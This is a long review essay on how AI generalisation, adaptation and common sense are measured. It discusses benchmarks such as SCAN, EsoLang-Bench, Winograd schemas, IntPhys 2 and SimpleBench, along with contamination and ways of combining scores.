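Someone who learns the invented verb "to dax" immediately understands "dax twice". In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) tested whether neural networks could do the same. Their test, SCAN, has 20,910 commands made from 13 words, and the network has to translate each into a series of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" means turn left twice, jump, then walk three times. Lake and Baroni divided the commands in different ways, each time training networks from scratch on some of the commands and testing them on the rest.

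| Commands in training | Commands in the test | Best average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A random 80% | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| Those needing up to 22 actions | Those needing 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" alone, other actions in all combinations | Combinations with "turn left" | 90.3% |
| "Jump" alone, other actions in all combinations | Combinations with "jump" | 1.2% |

The difference between "turn left" and "jump" shows that the networks generalised mostly to cases that resembled their training. Commands such as "walk left" also require a left turn, so the networks had often practised that action within longer sequences. They had produced a jump only in response to the single word. When Lake and Baroni added 32 different combinations with "jump" to the training, accuracy on the other combinations rose to 88.4%.

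Other early tests gave similar results. COGS tests whether a model can give the logical meaning of sentences. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, scored 96–99% on familiar forms and 16–35% on new ones, according to *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026).

Researchers have since found ways to get nearly perfect scores on both tests. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) notes that many of these methods need extra training data or special architectures that may not work elsewhere. One specialised system, in *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025), scored 99.6% on SCAN without training on its commands, but it received a specification of SCAN's grammar. A high score also may not carry over to a related test. In *Jump to better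 conclusions*, Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) reversed SCAN so that networks had to work out the command from the actions, and found that success in one direction did not guarantee success in the other.

A more ambitious approach is to train a network on thousands of small invented languages, so that it learns to work out a new language from a few examples. Lake and Baroni later used this method and reported high accuracy, which they presented as evidence of systematic generalisation. In *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) reproduced the network and got 95.2% on the standard test. They also found that 178 of the test's 200 languages used a combination of rule types that had already occurred in training, and only one contained a new type of rule.

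Willkomm and colleagues then changed one thing at a time. As commands grew from two symbols to eight, all lengths that had occurred in training, accuracy fell from 98.4% to 64.5%. At nine symbols, one more than in training, it was 16.3%. The network could also answer both parts of a two-rule chain correctly but fail to combine them. The researchers conclude that it recombines familiar pieces without having learned the rules. They regard controlled changes like these as stronger evidence than a benchmark score, and think the strongest evidence would come from recovering the rules from the network's internal calculations.

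These networks are tiny compared with commercial language models, so their failures may not apply to those models. *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs* (2026) tested larger models by asking them to write out the rules behind a set of data. Models that reason before answering, such as Gemini 2.5 and o3-mini, generally did better than models that don't, but still not well enough in most settings. Developers have replaced those models too, so this is better evidence of a trend than of current performance.

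### Altered rules

Changing a rule can show whether a model has learned a general method or a habit. In one item from *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025), the model must add 14 and 57 in base 8, where each column carries at eight instead of ten. The answer is 73, whereas ordinary addition gives 71. A model that understands carrying should be able to add in either base, but one that has mostly memorised patterns from ordinary arithmetic will tend to write 71.

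The best-known test of this kind is *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), which compared the performance of GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2 on normal and altered versions of tasks. It had 11 altered tasks, according to *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023). A separate check tested comprehension of the altered rule. For base 8, this could be a question about which number follows 7, where the right answer is 10. Without this check, a wrong answer on the task could just mean that the model had misread the instructions.

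The models did substantially worse on the altered versions, even where they usually passed the comprehension check. They still mostly beat random guessing, so they had some general ability, but less than their scores on the original versions suggested.

More recent small models have the same weakness. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The larger model's accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% under altered rules, and the smaller one's fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. The models tended to rely on memorised facts when these conflicted with the new rule.

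A model that shows a gap like this may still have some ability to follow the new rule. People who have always counted in tens also make mistakes in base 8, and they make fewer if they slow down and check their work. The result also depends on the harness, because a model that can run a short program will get base-8 sums right without doing the carrying itself.

### New domains

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tests models on 80 programming problems, from adding two numbers to classical algorithms, in five languages that hardly anyone uses. Brainfuck has only eight commands, which move along a strip of memory and change its contents. Programs in Shakespeare, another of the languages, look like plays. The code-sharing site GitHub had 684,596 projects labelled as Python, 2,028 as Brainfuck and 11 as Shakespeare, so the models' training data probably contained far less code in these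 languages than in Python. The model receives the language's documentation and a problem, and its program counts as a solution only if it passes all six checks.

The best models solved every problem in Python, but no model scored above 11.2% in any of the obscure languages, even with several attempts and error messages. With only the documentation or a few examples, the models solved nothing beyond the easiest quarter of the problems.

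Three months later, in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave models the same problems in four of the languages, but let them edit files, run programs and submit up to three answers per problem. GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%. Together, the two studies show that GPT-5.4's score in Brainfuck depended on what it was allowed to do.

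| What GPT-5.4 could do | Brainfuck problems solved |
|---|---|
| Read the documentation and answer once | 2.5% |
| Revise its answer up to five times after error messages | 6.2% |
| Experiment freely, but write all the Brainfuck itself | 36% |
| Experiment freely and write programs that produce Brainfuck | 98.8% |

Only the top row is a clean test of generalisation. In the rows below it, the model increasingly learns about the language as it works, which is adaptation. In the last row it also avoids much of the unfamiliar domain by writing a program in a familiar language, usually Python, that generates the Brainfuck. Turning an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one is a very useful general skill, and the prompts hadn't suggested this approach, though a sceptic could say that the model never learned to write Brainfuck properly.

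The tests with tools also revealed differences that ordinary benchmarks do not show. Six coding agents scored between 73.0% and 79.6% on SWE-bench Verified, which uses real bugs in popular Python projects, but between 11.3% and 99.7% on the obscure languages.

The low scores without tools are harder to interpret, because the languages are difficult as well as unfamiliar. Their inventors made them awkward on purpose, and few human programmers could write a sorting program in Brainfuck without running it. The Python scores show that the problems aren't too hard, but they don't show how much of the gap comes from unfamiliarity. A newly invented language as convenient as Python would test that better.

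### How contamination gets into a score

Developers collect training text from much of the public internet, where people post benchmark questions, discuss them and copy them into exercises. Developers usually try to remove these questions by searching for matching strings of characters or words. Such searches miss reworded questions and exercises that have a different story but the same solution.

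Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how often benchmark problems or their equivalents appear in the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish that data. They converted texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, searched for the closest matches to each test item, and had another AI model judge whether the matches were the same problem. They found at least one equivalent for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the CodeForces programming problems. No published filter they tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. The training data also contained at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic benchmark's test set word for word, an error that Olmo's developers have since corrected.

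To measure the effect on scores, they trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the items in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems in story form. Its accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. Even when reworded items made up only 4 in every 10,000 training examples, the rate they estimated for real training data, accuracy on the half left out of training rose by 10 to 11 points in three models. They found no natural duplicates of MuSR, so the experiment shows that contamination can raise scores, but not that published MuSR scores are too high.

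Held-out tests don't prevent this, because a model can still benefit from training on items very similar to the secret ones. Spiesberger and colleagues call the benefit "shallow generalization" when it extends to unseen items in the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. Training on MuSR items didn't improve performance on a similar set of detective puzzles, but Olmo 3 did so badly on those puzzles that the comparison is weak.

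Outsiders can't search the training data of most commercial models, so they look for indirect signs that a model has already seen the test questions. One method is to write new questions in the style of an old benchmark and compare the scores. Sharma and Chopra cite a study that did this for GSM8K and found that some models' accuracy was up to 8 points lower on the new questions.

A model's written reasoning can also reveal that it was trained on benchmark material. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta while solving an ARC grid puzzle that the testers had sent as numbers. These are the correct ARC colours, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours, so the model's training data almost certainly included ARC material.

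This supports the foundation's suspicion that models had trained on similar puzzles, although Chollet and colleagues couldn't tell whether developers had done so deliberately or how many points it added to the models' scores. The secret puzzles needn't have leaked, because the public ones use the same colour code.

### Predicting success from what a task demands

An average score doesn't show which new tasks a model will succeed at. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, tried to predict this from the abilities each task requires. Their method, ADeLe, has 18 scales covering areas of knowledge, abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds, and complications such as how unusual a test item is. A language model rates each item on every scale, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more.

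Tasks can be rated on separate scales for the different demands they make. For example, a puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might score 4 for understanding minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. A model with an ability of 2 on some scale will probably fail a task that demands 4, however good it is at everything else. The scale for unusualness helps to detect contamination, because success on only the most common items suggests that the model is recalling answers.

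Zhou and colleagues rated 16,108 items from 63 tasks and tested 15 models. They then trained a simple statistical predictor on the ratings. Its accuracy is measured by AUROC, the probability that it gave a randomly chosen item the model got right a better chance of success than a randomly chosen item the model got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

| Items to predict | GPT-4o | o1 | Weighted average, 15 models |
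|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Tasks the predictor hadn't trained on | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Benchmarks it hadn't trained on | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

The ratings contain useful information, since a predictor that instead used a much larger language model to read the questions averaged only 0.69 on new benchmarks. But predictions get worse as tasks become less familiar, especially for reasoning models such as o1. Zhou and colleagues attribute this mainly to gaps in their item collection, which has few very hard items. This shortage matters more now because models have improved a great deal since o1.

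Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article by some of the researchers, says the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. This is probably a loose description of the 0.88 in the table, which is an AUROC for familiar tasks. The two measures aren't interchangeable. Since o1 got 84% of the items right, always predicting success for it would give 84% accuracy but an AUROC of only 0.5.

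Forecasters can use the scales to state how far a system generalises, by giving the levels of demand it can meet on tasks it hasn't encountered. The scales don't yet indicate how well people would do. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) begins to address this by adjusting the levels to estimates of what share of the world's population would succeed at each item.

### Better generalisation or fewer new things

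Models trained on more kinds of data succeed at more kinds of task. This may be because broad training teaches general methods that also work on unfamiliar cases, or because it leaves fewer cases unfamiliar. Chollet and colleagues favour the second explanation for the models of 2025. They argue that AI reasoning is reliable only where the training data covers the subject well and the system can check its answers, whereas human reasoning doesn't depend on knowledge in the same way.

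The evidence for the coverage view is mixed. The networks tested in SCAN needed examples of "jump" in combinations, and training on reworded test items can raise a score without improving related abilities. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved open problems in mathematics, whose solutions can't have been in its training data. A supporter of the coverage view can reply that the data contained the methods. That reply is reasonable, but it makes the view harder to test, because most human discoveries would also count as covered if knowing a field's methods were enough.

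Success on a list of new cases can't prove which rule a system has learned, because more than one rule fits its answers. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Their answers fit addition, but they also fit "quus", an operation that gives the normal sum for numbers below 57 and 5 for everything else.

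Barman and colleagues suggest a practical approach, which is to measure how performance changes as cases get further from the training data. The performance of a system that has learned a rule should decline gradually, because longer problems leave more room for mistakes. In their addition tests, models were nearly perfect on numbers up to the length they had trained on, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. They also suspect that many tests of unfamiliar cases are still close to the training data. High scores on those tests would be weak evidence of how a system performs on more distant cases.

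A controlled training experiment would distinguish between the two explanations more directly. Developers could invent a domain, such as a programming language with its own rules, and keep it out of the training data. They would then train several models on increasingly broad collections of other material and test each on the invented domain, giving it the documentation but no practice. If models learn general methods from broad training, scores should rise even when the added material has nothing obvious in common with the invented domain. If broad training only increases coverage, scores should rise only when the added material resembles that domain.

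Both explanations could be partly true, and the balance between them could differ by subject. That balance matters most in situations that no training data can contain, such as a new technology or an unprecedented emergency. If coverage explains most of the progress, systems could do nearly all routine work by 2050 and still be unreliable in those situations.

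## Measuring common sense

People use "common sense" in at least three ways, which makes it harder to test than adaptability or generalisation. It can mean knowledge that everyone has, for example that a glass will fall if you let go of it. It can mean judgements that most people share, such as that it's rude to read over a stranger's shoulder. Or it can mean handling everyday situations competently, whatever one knows or believes. GESDA listed common sense among its properties without choosing between these meanings.

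Each meaning of common sense needs a different test. A tester can check knowledge with questions that have right answers. To check shared judgements, the tester has to survey people first, because the only right answers are what people believe. To check competence, the tester has to put the system in everyday situations, or at least show it some. A system can pass one kind of test and fail another. For example, a chatbot might correctly explain why a tilted cup spills, while a robot running on the same model tilts a cup and spills it.

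### The Winograd Schema Challenge

In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", readers take "it" to mean the trophy. If "small" replaces "large", they take "it" to mean the suitcase. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed testing AI systems with pairs of sentences like these. He called them Winograd schemas after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained a similar pair. The tester picks one sentence from each pair at random and asks what the pronoun refers to.

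The Winograd Schema Challenge seemed to require common sense because the two sentences in each pair have the same grammar. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) explains that any clue other than the changed word points to the same answer in both sentences, so that answer must be wrong for one of them. A program that always picks the nearest noun gets 50%, which is no better than guessing. People get around 95%, apparently because they know, for example, that an object won't fit if it is too big or its container is too small.

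The only contest on the challenge took place in 2016. Six systems entered, and the best answered 58% of the opening round correctly. Three years later, the language model RoBERTa scored 90.1%, according to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023). Without teaching it rules about containers, researchers had trained it on a great deal of ordinary text and then fine-tuned it by training it further on sentences similar to those in the challenge.

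Part of this success came from flaws in the test. In one sentence, a tree falls through a roof and somebody has to get "it" repaired. A system can work out that "it" means the roof without picturing the scene, because texts often mention repairing roofs and rarely mention repairing trees. Other researchers found that 37 of 273 sentences had giveaways of this kind. In a further study, researchers attributed high scores to lenient scoring, leftover clues and leaks from the training text, and found that scores dropped significantly after they corrected for these problems. If each version of a sentence counts separately, a program that answers "the trophy" to both versions gets 50%, but it gets nothing if it has to get both right.

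Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the challenge's organisers, conclude that solving Winograd schemas is not a proxy for common sense. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that engineers would find clever tricks for this one narrow problem. The models that later solved the schemas often chose the right noun but couldn't pick the correct explanation from a list, which a person who had understood the sentence could do. This failure supports calling their methods tricks, a charge critics could otherwise make against any successful method. Today's chatbots explain the trophy sentence fluently, but that isn't good evidence of common sense, because hundreds of articles discuss the example and the chatbots' training data almost certainly includes it.

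### Filtered benchmarks and their flaws

Good Winograd schemas are hard to write. Davis managed about three an hour, and the standard collection has only 285 sentences. Researchers who wanted thousands of items paid members of the public to write them, or had a language model write some of the text. They then used other models to remove the easy items.

WinoGrande, from 2019, has about 44,000 problems in the style of Winograd's. Its creators removed items that a simple program could solve from statistical patterns in the wording. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) describes HellaSwag, also from 2019, as a multiple-choice test in which the system chooses the most plausible way to continue a passage. A language model wrote the wrong endings, and the researchers kept the ones that other models had trouble telling apart from real endings. When HellaSwag came out, people scored over 95% and the best models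 under 48%. By 2023, GPT-4 also scored about 95%.

Filtering removes some shortcuts, but it makes the scores harder to interpret. A low score at release partly reflects the selection, because the creators threw out items that the models of the day found easy, so it doesn't mean that those models mishandled half of all everyday situations. Filtering can also preserve mistakes, because a good model will seem to fail an item whose official answer is wrong, and the item will look usefully difficult. Kocijan and colleagues say that WinoGrande's sentences are often flawed and fall well short of Levesque's rules.

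Davis also keeps a list of commonsense benchmarks, which had 157 entries by the time of that paper. In his survey, he concluded that such benchmarks are often flawed and leave many aspects of common sense untested, so researchers had no reliable way to measure how much of it AI systems have. *A Theoretically Grounded Benchmark for Evaluating Machine Commonsense* (2022) adds that researchers built many of the tests ad hoc, with no theory of what common sense includes. A high score on such a test may reflect ability in only a small and arbitrary part of the subject.

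Independent annotators often disagree about the official answers to common-sense tests, and relabelling contradicts up to a quarter of the answers in some benchmarks, according to recent audits described in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025). If 10% of a test's answers are wrong, someone with perfect judgement would score about 90%, and a model could score 97% only by reproducing some of the mistakes. Careful proofreading would fix such errors, but it wouldn't help where people sincerely disagree about what is obvious.

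### How far people agree

Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts of CSSLab, a computational social science laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania, measured that disagreement in *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense* (2024). They collected 4,407 short statements from news reports, political emails, books of aphorisms, AI databases and members of the public. The statements ranged from "A grain of sand is very small" to sayings about justice and morality. They then recruited 2,046 English-speaking US residents online. Each person was shown 50 random statements and said whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most other people would.

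The two questions produce two figures for each statement:

- Consensus is 2 × |share who agree − 0.5|. It is 0 if people split evenly and 1 if they are unanimous.
- Awareness is the share of people who correctly predict the majority's view.

A statement's "commonsensicality" is the square root of consensus × awareness, so it is high only if people agree and know that they agree. For example, 19 of 22 people agreed that "Experience is imperative to run a country", which gives a consensus of 2 × (0.86 − 0.5), or about 0.73. Of the 22, 21 thought that most others would agree, so awareness is 0.95 and the score is 0.83. Only 12 of 21 people agreed that "Eighty percent of success is showing up", which gives a consensus of 0.14. That statement would have scored only 0.38 even if everyone had predicted the majority correctly.

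Plainly worded factual statements about the physical world scored highest. Statements of fact scored about 9 points higher on average than statements of opinion. People who were good at reading others' emotions tended to be better at matching and predicting the majority, while age and gender made little difference.

Whiting and Watts then looked for collective common sense, a body of statements that a whole group of people accepts. They found very little, as only a small share of the people jointly accepted even a small share of the statements. This can happen even when most people accept each statement. If 90% of people accept each of 50 statements, and their doubts are unrelated, only 0.5% will accept all 50. SciTechDaily quotes Watts as saying that people feel strongly about common sense, but "we very often disagree with each other about what it says".

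The collection makes common sense look more contested than it is in daily life, because it includes many aphorisms and political claims, which people don't need a view on to do everyday tasks such as cooking dinner. A survey limited to statements like the one about sand would have found much more agreement. But the finding does make it harder to define the property in a forecast as "the common sense that everyone has", because there may be very little that everyone shares.

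### Language models as survey respondents

Nguyen and colleagues put the same questions to 35 language models. A model's consensus score was the share of statements on which it agreed with the human majority, and its awareness score was the share on which it correctly predicted the majority. Its overall score was the square root of their product. The researchers scored people the same way and compared each person with each model on the 50 statements that person had rated.

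The models averaged 71.9%. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, scored 82.3% and did better than 64.5% of the people, but 25 of the 35 models were below the human median. Claude 3 Opus, a leading model in early 2024, did better than only about a third of the people. A tenfold increase in model size added 8.6 points on average, yet Flan-T5-XXL, a small and old model, scored about the same as a version of GPT-4. The scores did not correlate significantly with how much users liked a model's answers.

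They also treated each model as a simulated population. If a model gave "yes" a probability of 70%, they counted this as 70% of the population agreeing. They then checked whether the statements that scored highly in this population also scored highly among real people. The best models had a correlation of 0.43 with the human scores. Two random halves of the human sample correlated at 0.60, so even a perfect imitation of one half wouldn't have scored much above 0.60. GPT-4o's correlation was only 0.13, partly because many models answer with near-total confidence where people are divided.

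These results are weak evidence of missing common sense. A 12-to-9 majority counts the same as a unanimous one in the individual score. With 21 raters, the standard error is about 11 percentage points, so another sample could easily have reversed such a narrow majority. Claude 3 Opus disagreed that eighty percent of success is showing up but predicted that most people would agree. It lost marks for this, though many readers would find its answer sensible. Nearly all the models scored much higher when Nguyen and colleagues counted only facts or statements about the physical world.

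The models are also mostly old, and all the raters came from one country. This can matter, as Kocijan and colleagues show with a Winograd schema that depends on gratitude for paying someone's college fees, which makes less sense where college is nearly free. The survey method is still the most suitable for a forecaster who means "judgements most people share" by common sense, provided the forecast names the population. Awareness is probably the better half of the score to use, since a system can understand what people take for granted without sharing every opinion.

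### Impossible events

Infants can't answer questions, so psychologists show them events and time how long they look. Infants tend to look longer at impossible events, such as a solid object passing through a wall. Researchers call this method violation of expectation, and they have adapted it for AI systems that process video.

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,416 realistic computer-generated videos to test four principles: objects continue to exist when out of sight, keep their shape, move along continuous paths, and don't pass through each other. The videos come in sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path, with or without a brick obstacle, and either changes course or rolls straight on. Rolling straight on is normal without the bricks and impossible with them, while changing course is normal only with them. A system therefore can't succeed by learning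 that one kind of movement, or the sight of bricks, means "impossible".

The researchers asked chatbot models whether each video was plausible. For models that predict how a video will continue and don't use language, the researchers measured surprise as the size of the prediction error, and expected it to be larger for the impossible version. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy in both cases.

| | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
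|---|---|---|---|
| People | Not reported | 96.4% | 92.4% |
| V-JEPA, a video-prediction model | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2, its successor | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, a chatbot model | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |

V-JEPA's two results are an example of narrow generalisation. It scored almost perfectly on the original test, which used simple scenes, but close to chance when the scenes became realistic and the camera moved, even though the physical principles had hardly changed.

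The human figures need some adjustment because they come from a majority vote of three people on each video, while the models got no such vote. If the three people made mistakes independently, a majority accuracy of 96.4% would imply that each was right only about 89% of the time. Their mistakes probably overlapped, so individual accuracy was probably between 89% and 96.4%. However, Bordes and colleagues reported each model's best result from many runs on the main set, which made the models look better. The gap between humans and models is far too large for either choice to explain.

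The scores are from 2025, however, and developers have since replaced all the chatbot models in the study. *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (2026) repeats that such models still score close to chance on tests of surprise, but it relies on earlier research for this. The results therefore don't show how GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would do.

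Surprise is also an imperfect measure. Most tests add up a model's prediction error over large areas of the picture, so a moving shadow away from the impossible event might raise it. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) proposes measuring the error only where and when the impossible event is visible. Psychologists have a similar problem with infants, who may look longer at a scene just because it is new to them.

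One team imitated infancy more closely by training models on recordings from cameras that infants wore on their heads, but these models also did poorly on IntPhys 2. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026) instead supplies a large collection of training videos based on tasks from child psychology. These videos might well teach a model that hidden objects still exist, but they would also weaken later tests of the same kind, because success after so much practice on the tasks is less impressive than an infant's.

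### What a scene implies

Common sense also includes working out what a picture doesn't show directly. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 522 questions about photographs, paintings and videos. In one, a person runs after a bus and stops, and the system has to infer why. The questions require no expert knowledge, and the answers are free text rather than multiple choice. People scored 93.1%, while the best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%.

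| Type of question | People | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Time and causes | 97.0% | 58.2% |
| Physical and spatial | 94.9% | 53.6% |
| Social | 89.1% | 46.1% |
| Abstract patterns and consequences | 89.2% | 55.6% |

Social questions, which concern the wants, beliefs and roles of people in a scene, were the hardest type for 21 of the 25 models. One example in Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) shows people around a light aircraft in a hangar. The people are crew, as the open access panels suggest, but Astra and two other leading models called them visitors on all three attempts. Astra's score fell to 6.6% when the researchers removed the pictures, so the models weren't just guessing from the wording.

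The design favours people, though not unfairly. Reviewers had to agree unanimously on every answer, and only 15% of the proposed questions were kept. This removed most of the situations in which people's common sense differs. The marking is also strict in places. When asked from which side a traveller entered a painted landscape, the models answered "the lower-left side" and got no credit, because the official answer is the bottom edge.

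A bigger concern is that the test may measure eyesight rather than common sense. This is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it is supposed to measure. Guo and colleagues rejected questions that could be settled by a close-up of the picture, yet they attribute 53% of the models' failures to perception, such as misjudging a size or missing a decisive detail. They attribute another 41% to failures to infer something unseen, and only 5% to failures of logic. A system that misjudges the width of a gap may still know that a car can't fit through a narrow one. The distinction hardly matters for a household robot, which would fail at its task either way, but it determines whether the low score is relevant to a forecast about common sense.

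### Trick questions

SimpleBench tests everyday reasoning using only text, so poor image recognition can't explain wrong answers. It has 213 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, many with misleading details. In one public example, which includes distracting arithmetic, the task is to work out how many whole ice cubes remain in a pan that is frying an egg. The answer is none, because they melt. Each question has six options, and the score is the average of five runs, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*.

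OpenAI's o1-preview once led SimpleBench with 41.7%, against a human baseline of 83.7%. By November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro was in first place with 76.4%, according to SimpleBench. *SimpleBench* (2026), the browser company Tabbit's record of the leaderboard on 8 September, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6%, GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5% and GPT-6 Astra at 83.6%. An earlier leader, Claude Fable, scored 81.9%, just below the human baseline, according to SimpleBench.

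The best models are level with the nine people who took the test, but the data are too limited to show that they are "above the human baseline". Each person answered 25 questions. Even if all 225 answers were independent, the standard error would be about 2.5 points, so the human average could plausibly lie anywhere from 79% to 89%. The nine also don't represent people in general, because all were native English speakers with at least secondary-school mathematics.

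GPT-6 Astra matched people on written questions but trailed them by nearly 40 points on pictures and videos. Forecasters could therefore reasonably say that leading models have reached the human level if their definition of common sense covers only written questions, but not if it includes understanding a scene.

### Seeing and intervening

Causal reasoning, the last property in GESDA's sentence, overlaps with common sense but has a more exact definition. It requires distinguishing between seeing and intervening. Suppose it rains on 30% of days, and a barometer reads low on 80% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones. Someone who sees a low reading should put the chance of rain at 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.07), or 77%. If they force the needle down by hand, the chance of rain stays at 30%. A system that has learned only which things occur together can't tell these two cases apart.

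CLadder, a benchmark that Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023, tests this distinction with about 10,000 questions. Each describes a small network of causes with probabilities. Some questions are about what can be inferred from an observation, some are about what would follow from an intervention, and others are about what would have happened if something had been different. A program calculates the correct answers. Some descriptions contradict everyday knowledge or use invented words, so recalling familiar facts doesn't help.

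GPT-4 answered about 62% of the questions correctly, or 70% with a prompt that led it through the steps. Guessing would score about 50%. The result is too old to indicate what current models can do. The design remains useful because it separates causal inference from knowledge of the world, but for the same reason it is a poor measure of everyday causal judgement. People who are very bad at calculating with probabilities can still know that moving a barometer's needle won't bring rain.

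### Blunders and error rates

Critics of AI often infer from a single mistake that a model has no common sense. When a model that can solve research problems in mathematics miscounts the coffee mugs in a photograph, for example, they argue that no sensible person would do that. The inference has some force, because knowledge of the everyday world should rule out certain answers, and a model that gives one of them may have been relying on patterns of words all along.

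But people make simple mistakes too. The nine people who took SimpleBench got about one question in six wrong, which doesn't mean they lacked common sense. Public blunders are also unrepresentative, because users share embarrassing answers rather than ordinary ones. A system that fails one simple question in a thousand will give about a thousand embarrassing answers to a million such questions. To judge the system, we need to compare how often it and people fail the same questions.

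*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), by Google DeepMind researchers, measures how often models make absurd mistakes. The researchers started from mistakes that people had posted on social media and wrote 544 new prompts of a similar kind, in groups of four variations. They included a question only if at least one of five models had failed it and the failure would seem absurd. Even on these questions, the top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try.

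The five models did worse when they had to be right every time, and were consistently correct on an average of 85.8% of groups. GPT-6.2 Astra led with 92.4%, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026). Consistency matters because ordinary activities involve long series of small judgements. A system that is right 97% of the time, with mistakes falling at random, gets 4 judgements in a row right 89% of the time and 16 in a row only 61% of the time. People's mistakes accumulate in the same way, so the fair comparison is with people who answer the same variations repeatedly.

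Few of these blunders directly concern common sense. Only 16 of the 544 prompts fall under commonsense and physical reasoning, and 8 under causal reasoning. Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which fits the results from the picture test. The miscounted mugs are better evidence of weak visual perception than of poor judgement.

An error rate does not show whether different people or models make the same mistakes. If three people are each right 90% of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right 97% of the time. If three models with the same accuracy all make the same mistakes, the vote stays at 90%. Guo and colleagues found that when at least five models got a question wrong, typically 80% of those models failed for the same reason. A colleague will often catch a person's lapse, whereas a second model may confirm the first one's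 mistake. Two systems with equal error rates can also differ in how much harm their errors do, because misjudging a bookshelf is less serious than misjudging a child near a staircase.

The critics are therefore right that the kind of mistake matters, but a single example can't establish how common it is. Error rates are better evidence if they come from a fair sample of everyday situations. None of the tests described here uses such a sample. Their creators chose items because models had failed them, because reviewers all agreed on them, or because they fitted a theory of infant development. A fairer test would record what happens in ordinary homes and workplaces, pick moments at random, and ask both people and AI systems what to do next. Most of the items would probably be very easy, and it would take thousands of them to measure a small error rate. The test would therefore be expensive,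 but it would show how often a system's common sense fails in practice.

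## Combining the measurements into one score

GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, but only 53.6% on questions about what pictures and videos imply, where people scored 93.1%. Its average score is about 77%. Someone who had forecast a system with "adaptability and common sense" might count that average as a pass, while a sceptic would say the system clearly failed on common sense. They disagree only about how to combine the scores, so a forecast needs a rule for uneven results.

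An exam average is a compensatory rule, because a good mark in one subject makes up for a bad one in another. GESDA's sentence joins its four properties with "and", which suggests a non-compensatory rule with a minimum for each, as in a driving test, where perfect parking doesn't make up for running a red light. But strict minimums magnify measurement error. If a system meets all four standards but each test has an independent 10% chance of wrongly failing it, the system will pass all four only 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of the time.

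### The ten-ability AGI score

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and 32 colleagues, uses a compensatory rule. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult, and scores each system from 0% to 100%.

The abilities in the score come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory of human intelligence. Psychologists built this theory with factor analysis, which groups together tests that the same people tend to do well on. The theory has a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and many narrow abilities at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes a version with 16 broad abilities, including smell, touch and physical coordination. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical abilities and use ten, each worth ten points.

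| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
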